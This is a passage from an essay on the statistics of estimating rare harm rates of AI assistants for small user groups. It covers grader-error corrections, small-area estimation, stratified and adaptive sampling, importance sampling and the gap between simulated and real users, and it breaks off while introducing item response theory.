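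Lee and colleagues compared the Rogan–Gladen correction with expert labels alone and reached a similar conclusion. By their formula, a grader with 90% sensitivity and specificity gives a more precise estimate than expert labels alone only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. If both are 99%, the true rate still has to be above 1%. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, none of the seven graders they tested was good enough to improve on human labels alone.

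The two corrections also need different labelled samples. Prediction-powered inference needs a sample in which the average difference between expert and grader labels is the same as in the traffic, so an old test set full of failures will bias it. Rogan–Gladen can use such a set if the grader's error rates are the same in the traffic. For a small group whose conversations have their own style, a fresh random sample from that group is safer with either method.

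### When experts disagree

Both methods treat the expert as always right. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that experts agree or have already settled their disagreements. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time when rating ChatGPT's responses to conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance. If each response had a correct rating and clinicians erred independently and equally often in both directions, 74% agreement would mean that each clinician was wrong about 15% of the time. At a harm rate of 1%, a false-positive rate anywhere near 15% would produce far more false positives than real cases.

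OpenAI's clinicians were rating difficult cases, so they would probably agree more often on ordinary conversations. But when failures are rare, raters can agree often without agreeing on which responses fail. Two raters who each fail a random 1% of responses will agree about 98% of the time, nearly always because both passed the response. A developer should therefore report how often a second expert confirms a failure found by the first.

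A majority vote among three clinicians would reduce an error rate of 15% to about 6% if their errors were independent. But clinicians may also disagree because they hold different views on how firmly an assistant should challenge a delusion, and a majority vote doesn't show this. Suppose three clinicians read 1,000 conversations, and at least one sees a failure in 40, at least two in 15 and all three in five. The harm rate is then 4%, 1.5% or 0.5%, depending on how many clinicians must agree, so readers need all three figures to judge a claim of "below 2%".

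Experts should also label without seeing the grader's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports that its labelling form showed the model's answer, which biases labellers towards that answer and makes the grader look more accurate than it is.

### What privacy puts out of reach

Two-phase sampling requires people to read the conversations of thousands of users who haven't been flagged as unusual. Many of those users would object, and the resulting labels, such as "shows signs of psychosis", are sensitive. Dobi and colleagues have an easier task than a developer who wants to estimate a harm rate per user, because their system labels content without using viewers' identities.

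OpenAI has said it plans to encrypt ChatGPT messages on users' devices and detect safety problems automatically, with human reviewers seeing only serious misuse and critical risks such as threats to someone's life. This would protect users, but if the limit on human review also covered research, experts could no longer label random unflagged conversations, so the developer couldn't measure the classifier's sensitivity on current traffic. Models could read the conversations instead, as they did in the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, but measuring how often the models are wrong would still require human labels.

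Staff time is also a limit. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had to review millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up with the disturbing ones.

Developers can instead ask users to donate their conversations, as researchers did with health conversations in four countries. Experts can then read everything donated, including conversations that no classifier would flag. But people in a crisis may be less willing to share their conversations, or less able to deal with the request, and those who agree may be the ones the assistant treated well. Developers can't tell how large that bias is from the donated conversations alone.

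## Borrowing information from other groups: small-area estimation

Even after searching the traffic, paying for expert labels and asking users for donations, a developer may have only 40 conversations from a small group. If none of them failed, the exact upper bound on the failure rate would still be 7.2%. But the developer usually also has thousands of graded conversations from other groups, and the system may treat some of those users much as it treats the small group. *Small-area estimation* is a family of methods that use other groups' data to improve the estimate for a group with few cases.

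### Direct, model-only and combined estimates

The "areas" were originally places where a survey had sampled few people. Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published the best-known version of the method in 1979, to estimate income in US places with fewer than 1,000 residents. An estimate from so few people could be far off by chance. The average for the surrounding county was steadier, but a village can be much richer or poorer than its county. Fay and Herriot combined the sample figures with predictions from a regression, which gave a smaller average error than either the sample figures or the county averages. The US Census Bureau then used the combined estimates in the income figures for a programme that shared federal revenue with local governments.

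An AI developer can use the same three estimates. The direct estimate uses only the group's own cases. The model-only estimate uses a regression to predict harm rates from features such as language, age or topic. The pooled estimate is a weighted average of the two.

*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) compared direct, regression and combined estimates of how accurately four small language models answered multiple-choice questions on different topics. The researchers drew 1,000 samples from each dataset and treated the score on the full dataset as the truth. The regression tended to be more accurate than the direct estimate for groups of up to 15 questions, but was often less accurate for larger groups. On average, the combined estimate's mean squared error was about 30% lower than the direct estimate's and 20% lower than the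 regression's.

The squared error of a direct estimate is inversely proportional to the number of cases, so reducing it by 30% is equivalent to having about 43% more cases. That would make 40 conversations as informative as 57, which is still far fewer than the 299 needed to rule out a harm rate of 1%. The combined estimate can also be slightly less accurate than the direct one. On one set of text-generation tasks, its squared error was 0.0016, compared with 0.0010 for the direct estimate.

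### The Fay–Herriot model

The model describes how a group's observed rate y comes about. The group's true rate θ differs from the regression's prediction m by a deviation of its own, and the observed rate differs from the true rate by sampling error:

θ = m + group deviation (variance σ²)

y = θ + sampling error (variance d)

If both differences follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of θ is:

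pooled estimate = γy + (1 − γ)m, where γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

The weight γ is close to one when a group has many cases, because d is then small, and close to zero when it has few. Statisticians call moving an estimate towards the prediction *shrinkage*.

Suppose the system fails in 6 of 40 conversations with a small group, or 15%. The regression predicts a 3% failure rate for such a group, and groups' true rates typically differ from their predictions by 3 percentage points, so σ is 0.03. The sampling variance is 0.15 × 0.85 / 40, or about 0.0032. Then γ is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.0032), or about 0.22, and the pooled estimate is 0.22 × 15% + 0.78 × 3%, or about 5.6%.

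The estimate now looks much more precise. The standard error drops from 5.6 percentage points to 2.6, and the upper bound drops from 27% to 10%. A direct estimate would need about 180 conversations to reach the same standard error.

If the group is as ordinary as the model assumes, the six failures were mostly bad luck and 5.6% is the better estimate. But if the system's true failure rate for this group is 15%, the pooled estimate is less than half of it. The upper bound is also below 15%, because under the model a true rate that high is four standard deviations above the prediction and therefore nearly impossible. Even 20 failures in 40 conversations would give an upper bound of only 13.5%. For a group with a true rate of 15%, this bound would be too low practically every time, while the exact direct bound would be too low at most 5% of the time.

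The answer also depends heavily on σ:

| Assumed between-group standard deviation | γ | Pooled estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.03 | 3.4% | 5% |
| 3 points | 0.22 | 5.6% | 10% |
| 6 points | 0.53 | 9.4% | 16% |
| 10 points | 0.76 | 12.1% | 20% |

The developer has to estimate σ from the spread among groups, often only a handful. Even if the developer knew the true rates of ten groups exactly, an observed spread of 3 points would be compatible with a σ anywhere from 2.1 to 5.5 points.

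The sampling variance is another weak point. In the example it is calculated from the group's own failures, so a worse result makes the data look noisier and lowers their weight. If none of the 40 conversations fail, the estimated variance is zero, γ is one and the pooled estimate is 0% with no margin of error. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates the variance from all groups together. If the developer calculates the variance from the predicted rate of 3%, which is also reasonable, γ rises to 0.55 and the pooled estimate rises from 5.6% to 9.6% with the same data.

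Kawano and colleagues point out that the model's assumptions matter most in the small groups that borrow the most information. A normal distribution fits rare harms particularly poorly. With an average of 3% and a standard deviation of 3 points, it would give about 16% of groups a negative harm rate. Analysts often avoid this by working with the logarithm of the odds, but that is undefined for a group with no failures. It is safer to model the number of failures directly with a binomial distribution.

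### Regression with poststratification

*Multilevel regression with poststratification* can use such a binomial model. It also corrects for a test set whose mix of users differs from the real one. The analyst divides the population into cells, models the outcome in each cell, and averages the predictions, weighting each cell by its known population size. *Areal Disaggregation* (Wu, Lindgren and Hanson, 2026) explains this method for health surveys.

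Suppose a developer has 400 graded conversations with users in crisis and divides them by age and language:

| Cell | Test conversations | Failures | Direct estimate | Regression's prediction | Share of real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, English | 240 | 5 | 2.1% | 2.4% | 40% |
| Adults, other languages | 60 | 4 | 6.7% | 5.6% | 25% |
| Teenagers, English | 95 | 6 | 6.3% | 5.6% | 20% |
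| Teenagers, other languages | 5 | 0 | 0% | 12.8% | 15% |

The predictions come from a logistic regression, which models the odds of failure. In these invented data, the odds are about 2.5 times as high for teenagers as for adults, and for other languages as for English. The regression multiplies the two effects, so teenagers writing in other languages have about six times the odds of adults writing in English. That gives them a predicted harm rate of 12.8%, although none of their five conversations failed.

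Poststratification then weights each prediction by the cell's share of real conversations. This gives a harm rate of 5.4% for all users in crisis, compared with 3.8% in the test set, which contained too many English-speaking adults.

A multilevel version of this simple regression would also give each cell its own deviation from the prediction and shrink those deviations towards zero, as the Fay–Herriot model does. Four cells are too few to estimate how strong the shrinkage should be, so the method is more useful with dozens of cells.

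In this example, borrowing information raised the estimated failure rate, so the method doesn't always favour the developer. But the 12.8% estimate depends on the assumption that the effects of age and language multiply. If the assistant fails to recognise teenage slang in Swahili, the true rate could be much higher, and five conversations without a failure only rule out rates above 45%.

The weights must also be based on evidence. Health researchers typically take them from a census, but no census covers distressed teenagers who use a chatbot, so the developer has to estimate each cell's share of real conversations with a classifier, whose errors carry over into the result. If the last cell made up only 5% of real conversations and English-speaking adults made up 50%, the overall estimate would be 4.3% instead of 5.4%.

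### What pooling has gained in tests of AI systems

Combining traits produces very small groups even in large datasets. Herlihy and colleagues evaluated a model that predicts which diabetes patients will soon return to hospital. Of the 5,000 patients in their evaluation set, 2,689 were women and 620 were women over 80, but only six were Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of race, age and sex had fewer than 25 patients.

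Their regression has a term for each race, age band and sex, and another for each combination. A penalty shrinks the terms and removes those the data do not support. With no penalty, the regression reproduces the direct estimates, and with a very large one it gives every group the same rate. Cross-validation, which tests the model on data not used to fit it, sets the penalty between these extremes.

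This made the estimates far more accurate for groups of 25 or fewer, though two older shrinkage methods did about as well. The intervals improved less. They were at most 20% narrower than the direct ones, and their *coverage*, the share of intervals that contain the true value, stayed close to the stated level. Fogliato and colleagues also got intervals about 20% narrower, but in their tests coverage was mostly above 90% rather than at the intended 95%. The intervals matter because a safety claim depends on the end of the interval, not the estimate in the middle. Narrowing a direct interval by 20% would otherwise take about 56% more cases.

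A developer can also borrow information from other organisations that use the same model. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this that needs only each organisation's group averages, group sizes and an estimate of the variance, not its raw data. In one test, the researchers trained a model on California census data to predict income, then estimated its error rate for groups in 50 other states and territories. Sharing results halved the typical error of the direct estimates and made only two of the 50 worse. In a speech-recognition test with 20 sets of recordings, estimation errors fell by a factor of 2 to 3.5 in every set.

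The researchers reassigned about half of the recordings at random to make the speech sets resemble each other. SureMap still beat the competing methods without this reassignment. A crisis line and a school that use the same assistant could share results in this way, but the benefit would depend on how similarly the assistant behaves in the two settings.

Kawano and colleagues applied the Fay–Herriot model to their prediction-powered estimates of a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task, with about 27 graded answers for each. The weak predictor was one earlier model's answers, and the strong one was the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly. The typical errors were:

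| Method | Weak predictor | Strong predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Graded answers only | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Graded answers and predictor, no pooling | 0.080 | 0.074 |
| Both, with pooling across task types | 0.075 | 0.061 |
| Both, with more pooling between related task types | 0.072 | 0.059 |

The best method reduced the error by 28%, and every method's 95% intervals had average coverage between 93% and 95%. Pooling without a predictor, towards a common average, barely helped. Most of the gain came from knowing which task types were likely to be hard.

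For a safety test, the obvious predictor is each group's harm rate under the previous version of the system. This would work well if the update affected all groups similarly. But if the update made the system worse for only one group, which is when an accurate estimate matters most, the old results would pull that group's estimated harm rate too low.

Kawano and colleagues also tried pooling on the user-rated chatbot responses, divided into 63 groups by model and type of conversation. In the quarter of groups with the least precise direct estimates, pooling with a good set of predictors cut the average interval from 15 points to 7 on a 100-point scale. They suggest that pooling could be more useful still for rare outcomes, but their results do not show this because accuracy and satisfaction are not rare.

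In the work closest to safety testing, *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray used tests of how well models resist adversarial prompts. Their hierarchical model, which shares information across related prompts, reduced the average error by between 4% and 73%. Because that range is so wide, a developer can't assume a large gain on a new test.

### When the intervals are too narrow

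US education officials face a similar problem. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a school test, publishes a group's average for a state only if at least 62 of the group's students there have results. In some years, this has left American Indian and Alaska Native students without a published result in more than 40 states. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (Yavuz and Kaplan, 2026) tested whether pooling data across states could fill such gaps.

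Yavuz and Kaplan simulated a student population that matched published results, so they knew every group's true average, and drew repeated samples from it. The standard hierarchical model gives each state its own overall level but assumes that the gaps between racial groups are the same in every state. Yavuz and Kaplan call its estimates "efficient but overconfident". The model's 95% intervals contained the true average 72% of the time in ten states that resembled the country as a whole, and 50% of the time in ten that did not. For Asian students in Alaska, with about 26 in a typical sample, the intervals contained the true average 2% of the time.

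The researchers describe the simulation as a conservative test because its basic structure matched the standard model's assumptions. That is doubtful, since they then adjusted the simulated population to match published averages for each state and group, which probably reintroduced differences that the model couldn't represent. But a developer's real users won't match a model's assumptions either.

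Yavuz and Kaplan's own model lets the gaps vary from state to state and estimates by how much. Its coverage was 93% in both sets of states, but in the typical states its average error was 10.8 points on the 500-point scale, compared with 5.2 for the standard model. Much of this came from groups with three students or fewer, whose true averages happened to be close to the national average for their group. In the unusual states, their model was more accurate for groups of more than 30 students, with an average error of 5.2 points instead of 6.4. But Yavuz and Kaplan found no gain in precision over direct estimates in this simulation, so most of the apparent benefit of pooling disappeared once the intervals reflected the real uncertainty.

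Yavuz and Kaplan also compared the models on real test results from 78 countries. In some countries, students born abroad did much better than native students, and in others much worse. For groups of 30 students or fewer, the average 95% interval was 109 points wide with direct estimates, 79 with the flexible model and 6 with the standard one. The standard model's intervals were about as narrow for a handful of students as for thousands, which is a reason to doubt them. When Yavuz and Kaplan let the standard model's gap between native and foreign-born students vary by country, it performed almost as well as their own model. The problem was therefore the assumption of equal gaps, not pooling itself. A developer makes the same kind of assumption by supposing that a crisis raises the harm rate by the same factor in every language.

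Priors can also cause overconfidence. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute for hierarchical Bayesian analysis of AI evaluations, including those with fewer than 20 results. One example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The prior gives only a 5% probability that the standard deviation between the two domains exceeds about 0.2 in log-odds. The model scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, a difference of about 1.8 in log-odds, but the thousands of answers easily outweighed the prior.

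The same prior could determine the result for a small group. Suppose the average harm rate is 3% and the standard deviation is 0.2. Six failures in 40 conversations, a rate of 15%, would then raise the group's estimate only to about 3.6%. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the prior before using it. In this example, nearly all simulated groups would have harm rates between about 2% and 4.4%, so a developer who thinks 15% is possible would know to choose a wider prior.

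Their rule for declaring two results equivalent is riskier. It applies when the narrower of two intervals lies entirely inside the wider one, so equivalence is easier to declare when there is little data. With one failure in 20 conversations and a flat prior, a group's 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 21%. Under the rule, this group would count as equivalent to a large group with a harm rate close to 2%. A fixed margin, as in a non-inferiority test, avoids this problem.

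Despite these problems, it is still important to account for the structure of the data. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a follow-up to *HiBayES*, found that methods that ignore this structure give biased results. It also compared a hierarchical model with the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related results. The hierarchical model's estimates of how reasoning affects performance were four times less sensitive to the amount of data, although a stable estimate can still be wrong about an unusual group.

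### Can a pooled estimate support a safety claim?

Supporters of pooling can point out that governments have long distributed money based on pooled estimates, and that the intervals in Kawano and colleagues' study had nearly the right coverage. Without pooling, the smallest groups often get no estimate, and readers may wrongly take its absence as evidence of safety. Direct estimates from constructed tests also depend on the assumption that the tests resemble real conversations.

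The main objection is that these successes are averages over many groups. If intervals for 33 task types had 98% coverage and those for a 34th had 0%, the average would still be 95%. Average coverage is a sensible standard for a government dividing a budget among thousands of villages, but a poor one for a claim about users in crisis, whom the developer singled out because the system may treat them differently. Khodak and colleagues warn that shrinkage makes groups look more alike than they are and can lead to overly optimistic conclusions about fairness.

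A developer can test this objection on groups large enough for their true rates to be known fairly well. For each group, the developer picks 40 conversations at random, calculates the pooled upper bound as if the group had no others, and compares that bound with the rate in the group's remaining conversations. To show with 95% confidence that the bounds hold for at least 95% of such groups, the developer needs to test 59 groups and find no bound that is too low, by the same arithmetic as for a zero-failure test. If the developer tests 20 groups and one bound is too low, the method could still be failing for up to 22% of such groups, at the same confidence level. Groups large enough for this check may also differ from the small ones that need pooling.

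If there are no large groups, the developer can use cross-validation and compare the model's estimates with direct estimates from held-out data. Those direct estimates are noisy, so a simple comparison exaggerates the model's error. In Kawano and colleagues' study of user ratings, the simple comparison gave four times the true error, while their corrected version gave 1.07 times. The corrected score is useful for choosing between models, but they averaged it over groups, so it does not show the error for any particular group.

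The developer should also repeat the analysis with different priors. Yavuz and Kaplan tried five priors on data from 78 countries. Four gave nearly identical results, and the fifth roughly doubled the estimated variation in the gaps for immigrant students and widened the intervals. Yavuz and Kaplan expect the prior to matter more with 10 to 20 areas, which is closer to the number of languages or age bands a developer might compare. In the example with 40 conversations, the upper bound on the harm rate ranged from 5% to 20% depending on the assumed variation between groups. A claim that the rate is "below 12%" would therefore depend more on that assumption than on the conversations.

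The sceptics have the stronger case when the claim is that a named group's harm rate is below a limit. That claim should be based on the direct upper bound. The developer can publish the pooled estimate next to it, with γ to show how much of the estimate comes from the group's own cases. The developer could rely more on pooling if it had dozens of comparable groups, bounds that held up in the checks, and direct results consistent with the predictions.

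The example fails the last condition. If the true rate were 3%, six or more failures in 40 conversations would occur about 0.1% of the time. It is better to treat this result as a warning that the group may be unusual than to average it with results from other groups, and it makes sense to collect more conversations from the group.

Pooled estimates are better suited to deciding where to test next, because a wrong guess wastes some test cases but doesn't falsely reassure anyone. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes software that uses a hierarchical model to stop testing an item or task once its interval is narrow enough. With intervals like the 6-point ones in the education study, this rule would end testing far too early for the groups that most need it, so a developer should also set a minimum number of cases for each group.

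## Concentrating tests where failures are likely

A developer can test more conversations from a small group it suspects is unusual, or of any kind in which failures seem likely, than random sampling would supply. The extra tests distort the estimate of the overall harm rate, but the developer can correct for this if it knows how it chose the cases.

### Oversampling a small group

Suppose a service has 10 million conversations, of which 10,000 (0.1%) come from a small group. The system fails in 20% of those and in 0.5% of the others. The developer tests 1,000 conversations from the group and 9,000 others, and finds 200 failures in the first sample and 45 in the second. Pooling the samples gives a failure rate of 2.45%, nearly five times the true overall rate of 0.52%.

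To correct this, the developer weights each failure by the number of conversations it represents. It tested one in ten of the group's conversations, so each failure there counts as 10. It tested one in 1,110 of the others, so each failure there counts as 1,110. The total is 200 × 10 + 45 × 1,110 = 51,950 failures, or 0.52% of 10 million. This method is called inverse-probability weighting, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. It works for any sampling plan that gives every conversation a known, nonzero chance of selection. The developer doesn't need weights to estimate the group's own harm rate, because it sampled at random within the group.

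In 1934, Jerzy Neyman described how to divide a fixed number of tests so that the overall estimate is as precise as possible. Each group's number of tests should be proportional to its prevalence p times the standard deviation of its results:

n ∝ p√(h(1 − h))

For the small group, this is 0.001 × 0.4, or 0.0004. For everyone else, it is 0.999 × 0.0705, or about 0.0705. The small group therefore gets about 56 of 10,000 tests.

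| Allocation of 10,000 tests | Tests for the small group | Standard error, group's rate | Standard error, overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 10 | 12.6 points | 0.072 points |
| Neyman | 56 | 5.3 points | 0.071 points |
| Fixed oversampling | 1,000 | 1.3 points | 0.074 points |
| Equal split | 5,000 | 0.6 points | 0.100 points |

Neyman's rule is best for estimating the overall failure rate, but it assigns few tests to the small group because the group hardly affects that rate. Testing 1,000 of the group's conversations instead of 56 makes the estimate for the group four times as precise and barely reduces the precision of the overall estimate. If the group were as safe as everyone else, Neyman's rule would give it only ten tests. But 56 tests without a failure would still leave an upper bound of 5.2% on the group's failure rate, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299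 tests without a failure. A developer who wants to make a claim about the group should therefore set aside the tests needed for that claim first, then divide the rest.

The rule also requires standard deviations that nobody knows before testing. *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* (2019) describes a method that estimates them during testing. It tests two cases from each group, estimates the variance, and adds a bonus that shrinks as the group gets more cases. When harms are rare, both cases will nearly always be safe and the estimated variance will be zero, so at first the bonus alone determines where to test next.

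### Searching for the worst group

Sometimes the developer wants to find the group with the highest harm rate and doesn't know where to look. Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, proposed an algorithm for a related problem, collecting training data from the groups that a model finds hardest. Without the training step, it becomes a testing procedure:

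1. Test a few cases from every group.
2. Calculate an upper bound on each group's harm rate.
3. Test another case from the group with the highest upper bound.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.

Suppose the first round produces these results:

| Group | Cases | Failures | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| B | 50 | 1 | 9.1% |
| C | 50 | 2 | 12.1% |
| D | 20 | 0 | 13.9% |

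The next case comes from group D, which has had no failures but very few tests. After four more safe cases, D's upper bound falls to 11.7% and the algorithm moves on to group C. It therefore concentrates its tests on groups with high observed failure rates and groups with few tests.

Shekhar and colleagues add a rule called forced exploration. If any group has fewer than t^ξ cases after t rounds, where ξ is between 0 and 1, the next case comes from the group with the fewest. With 20 groups and ξ set to 0.5, every group will have at least about 100 cases after 10,000 rounds. The rule keeps any group from being neglected, but 100 cases is only a third of what a zero-failure test of a 1% limit requires.

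*Adaptive Sampling for Estimating Distributions* (Kartik, Sood and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to Covid-19, using data from a survey in Los Angeles County. The researchers wanted to estimate the share of people with antibodies in each of several groups, such as ethnic groups, and to keep the error small even in the group with the least accurate estimate.

Adaptive search works best when one group has a very high harm rate. Suppose a developer tests 30 cases from each of 20 groups. A group with a harm rate of 20% will show at least two failures 99% of the time, while a group with a rate of 0.5% will do so only 1% of the time. After these 600 tests, the developer can concentrate on one or two suspect groups. However, a group with a harm rate of 2% will show no failures 55% of the time.

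The search also tends to make observed harm rates too low, because a group that shows little harm at first by chance gets few further tests that could correct its rate. The exact upper bound no longer holds, because it assumes that the developer fixed the number of cases beforehand. One solution is to use the search only to choose a group, and then test a fresh sample of a fixed size from it.

The goal of an adaptive audit matters as much as its algorithm. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) measures unfairness across many groups in a way that depends on how common each kind of case is, so, as the paper notes, disparities in very rare kinds of case contribute little to the measure. An auditor whose only goal is to estimate this measure accurately therefore has little reason to test the smallest groups.

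### Choosing individual cases

*Active testing* selects individual cases instead of whole groups. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use a second model, often a smaller one, to predict how badly the tested model will do on each unlabelled case. They then draw cases at random, favouring those with a high predicted error, and obtain correct labels only for the cases drawn. Finally, they weight each result. If the pool contains N cases and a case has probability q of being the next one drawn, its weight is approximately:

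weight = 1 / (Nq)

If a case is five times as likely to be drawn as it would be under random sampling, it counts a fifth as much in the estimate. Without this weighting, the estimate would mostly reflect the hard cases. On text-classification tasks, the method typically reduced the error of the estimate by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling. It did poorly in one setting because many of the dataset's labels were wrong.

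The weights can also make the estimate worse. If the second model is confident about a case that the tested model gets wrong, the case is unlikely to be selected but gets a huge weight if it is. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that such mismatches made weighted active testing no better than random sampling on tasks where models write out their answers. Its method instead asks a smaller model each question ten times, groups the questions by how much the answers vary, and applies an approximate version of Neyman's rule to the groups. This saved an average of 22.9% of the labels.

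The formula includes a large constant so that no group gets too few tests. As a result, it never samples one group more than about 1.7 times as densely as another, apart from a minimum of one case each. A group that makes up 0.1% of cases would get at most 17 of 10,000 tests. This may suit accuracy benchmarks, where errors are common, but it would not help much with testing a small group of users.

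*Importance sampling* goes much further towards the places where failures are likely. If p(x) is the probability of a case in real use and q(x) is its probability under the sampling plan, the estimated harm rate is:

h = (1/n) Σ fᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here fᵢ is 1 if case i fails and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the true harm rate is 0.01%, and a risk score identifies 1% of conversations that contain 90% of all failures. The developer draws half of its 10,000 tests from that 1% and finds about 45 failures, while a random sample of the same size would contain about one. Without weights, the harm rate would appear to be 0.45%, or 45 times its true value.

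With weights, the estimate is correct on average, but individual estimates vary. Usually the 5,000 tests from the other conversations contain no failures, and the estimate is about 0.009%. About one time in 20, they contain at least one failure, and a single failure carries enough weight to raise the estimate to 0.029%.

Concentrating tests doesn't lower the upper bound on the overall harm rate. If 5,000 tests in the other 99% of conversations find no failures, the harm rate there could still be as high as 0.06%, which is six times the true overall rate. A random sample of 10,000 with one failure would give an upper bound of 0.047%. Concentrated tests help find failures, but ruling them out also requires many tests where failures seem unlikely.

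### Rare answers to a single prompt

Researchers have recently applied importance sampling to a narrower question, the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one particular prompt. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns of "under-coverage", where the sampling plan gives too little probability to some possible failures. The few that are sampled then receive extremely large weights, and the estimate can collapse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling over inputs often finds no failures for the rarest targets and so estimates their probability as zero.

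*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that samples from the original model, without a separate sampling plan. The model writes many answers at once, pausing at intervals. At each pause, the method groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to turn harmful, copies some answers in groups that have few, and drops some in groups that have many. It adjusts the answers' weights so that each group keeps its total probability.

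In a test on toxic stories from a very small model, the method's average estimate for one prompt over 40 runs was 0.00125%, very close to the reference value of 0.00124%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the reference value is itself uncertain. It comes from about a million ordinary samples, which at that rate contained only about 13 toxic stories, so the true probability could be anywhere from 0.0007% to 0.0021%. The standard deviation between runs was also larger than the estimate itself, so a developer could learn little from a single run.

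In a second experiment, the researchers reused samples after widening the definition of toxic. Two methods trained to find stories that met the old definition gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had rarely produced the milder stories that the new definition included. The best versions of the new method were within about 2%. A developer who has kept only the cases that looked harmful under the old definition may have to start again when the definition changes.

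### Constructed tests and simulated users

Real conversations from a small group are scarce, so developers often write test cases themselves or have a language model play the user. According to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), practitioners commonly recommend a varied set of 10 to 50 cases that covers unusual situations. A developer who simulates users with a language model can produce thousands of cases.

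The main problem with constructed tests is that nobody knows how likely a scenario writer was to produce a particular conversation, and adding more cases doesn't solve it. Without these selection probabilities, evaluators can't weight the test results to estimate the failure rate in real use. If 3,000 simulated conversations contain no failures, the upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate applies only to conversations with that simulator.

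Suppose half of a developer's test scenarios feature users who say they are suicidal, and half feature users who only hint at it. The system fails in 2% of the first kind and 20% of the second, or 11% overall. If hints make up 10% of real crisis conversations, the overall failure rate in those conversations would be 3.8%. If they make up 60%, it would be 12.8%. The developer could estimate the real mix from traffic, but would still have to assume that simulated hints resemble real ones.

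*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely simulated users resemble real people by giving the same 165 customer-service tasks to 451 people and 31 simulators, all dealing with the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators, so the simulator with the highest success rate understated the agent's failure rate by about 40%. Simulators tended to provide all the details at once and stay polite. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, one of the simulators.

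More capable models were not reliably better simulators, and a prompt based on the study's own findings made one simulator less realistic overall. The automatic success check also had problems. People judged that 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded.

For small groups, it matters more whether a simulator represents some users better than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 online shopping tasks. They chose three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, based on how often an agent had succeeded with simulated users. The levels ranged from 0% to 100% success, so the simulated average was 50%. With real users, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular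 English. The simulated average was therefore about right for the first group but about 11 points too high for the second.

The average gap between simulated and real success at each level was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English, at 20.3 points compared with 11.7. Chance probably accounts for some of both gaps, because the researchers assigned each task to a level after only five simulated runs. Chance is less likely to explain the difference between the groups, because both completed tasks from the same pool.

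Simulated users may also react to the assistant differently than real users do. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, used real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed a user's view. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It tended to object when the assistant was wrong, even if the assistant was agreeing with the view the simulator was supposed to hold. In a test of how an assistant handles delusions, such a simulator might abandon the delusion on its own.

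Other simulators came closer to the real difference between challenges and endorsements, although two Claude models pushed back far more often than people did. Language models did all the labelling, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Huang recommends checking each simulator separately.

There is some evidence for simulators. In *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025), GPT-4o closely matched three physicians who played patients seeking a referral. But a language model may match physicians playing patients more closely than it would match patients who are actually frightened.

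None of these comparisons focused on children or people in crisis, so the size and even the direction of the error for those groups are unknown. A cooperative simulator would make a system look safer than it is, while one instructed to provoke a failure, like the simulated psychiatric patients described earlier, could make it look less safe. Zhou and colleagues suggest running broad comparisons with simulators and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to check the conclusions. Constructed tests are still useful without that step, because a single failure in a realistic scenario shows that the system can fail.

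### When ten questions are enough

Some recent results seem to suggest that safety testing needs very few cases. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks for *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), a study with senior authors from the UK AI Security Institute. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score, a reduction of 97% to 99%.

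The method comes from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which describes how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The probability of a safe answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

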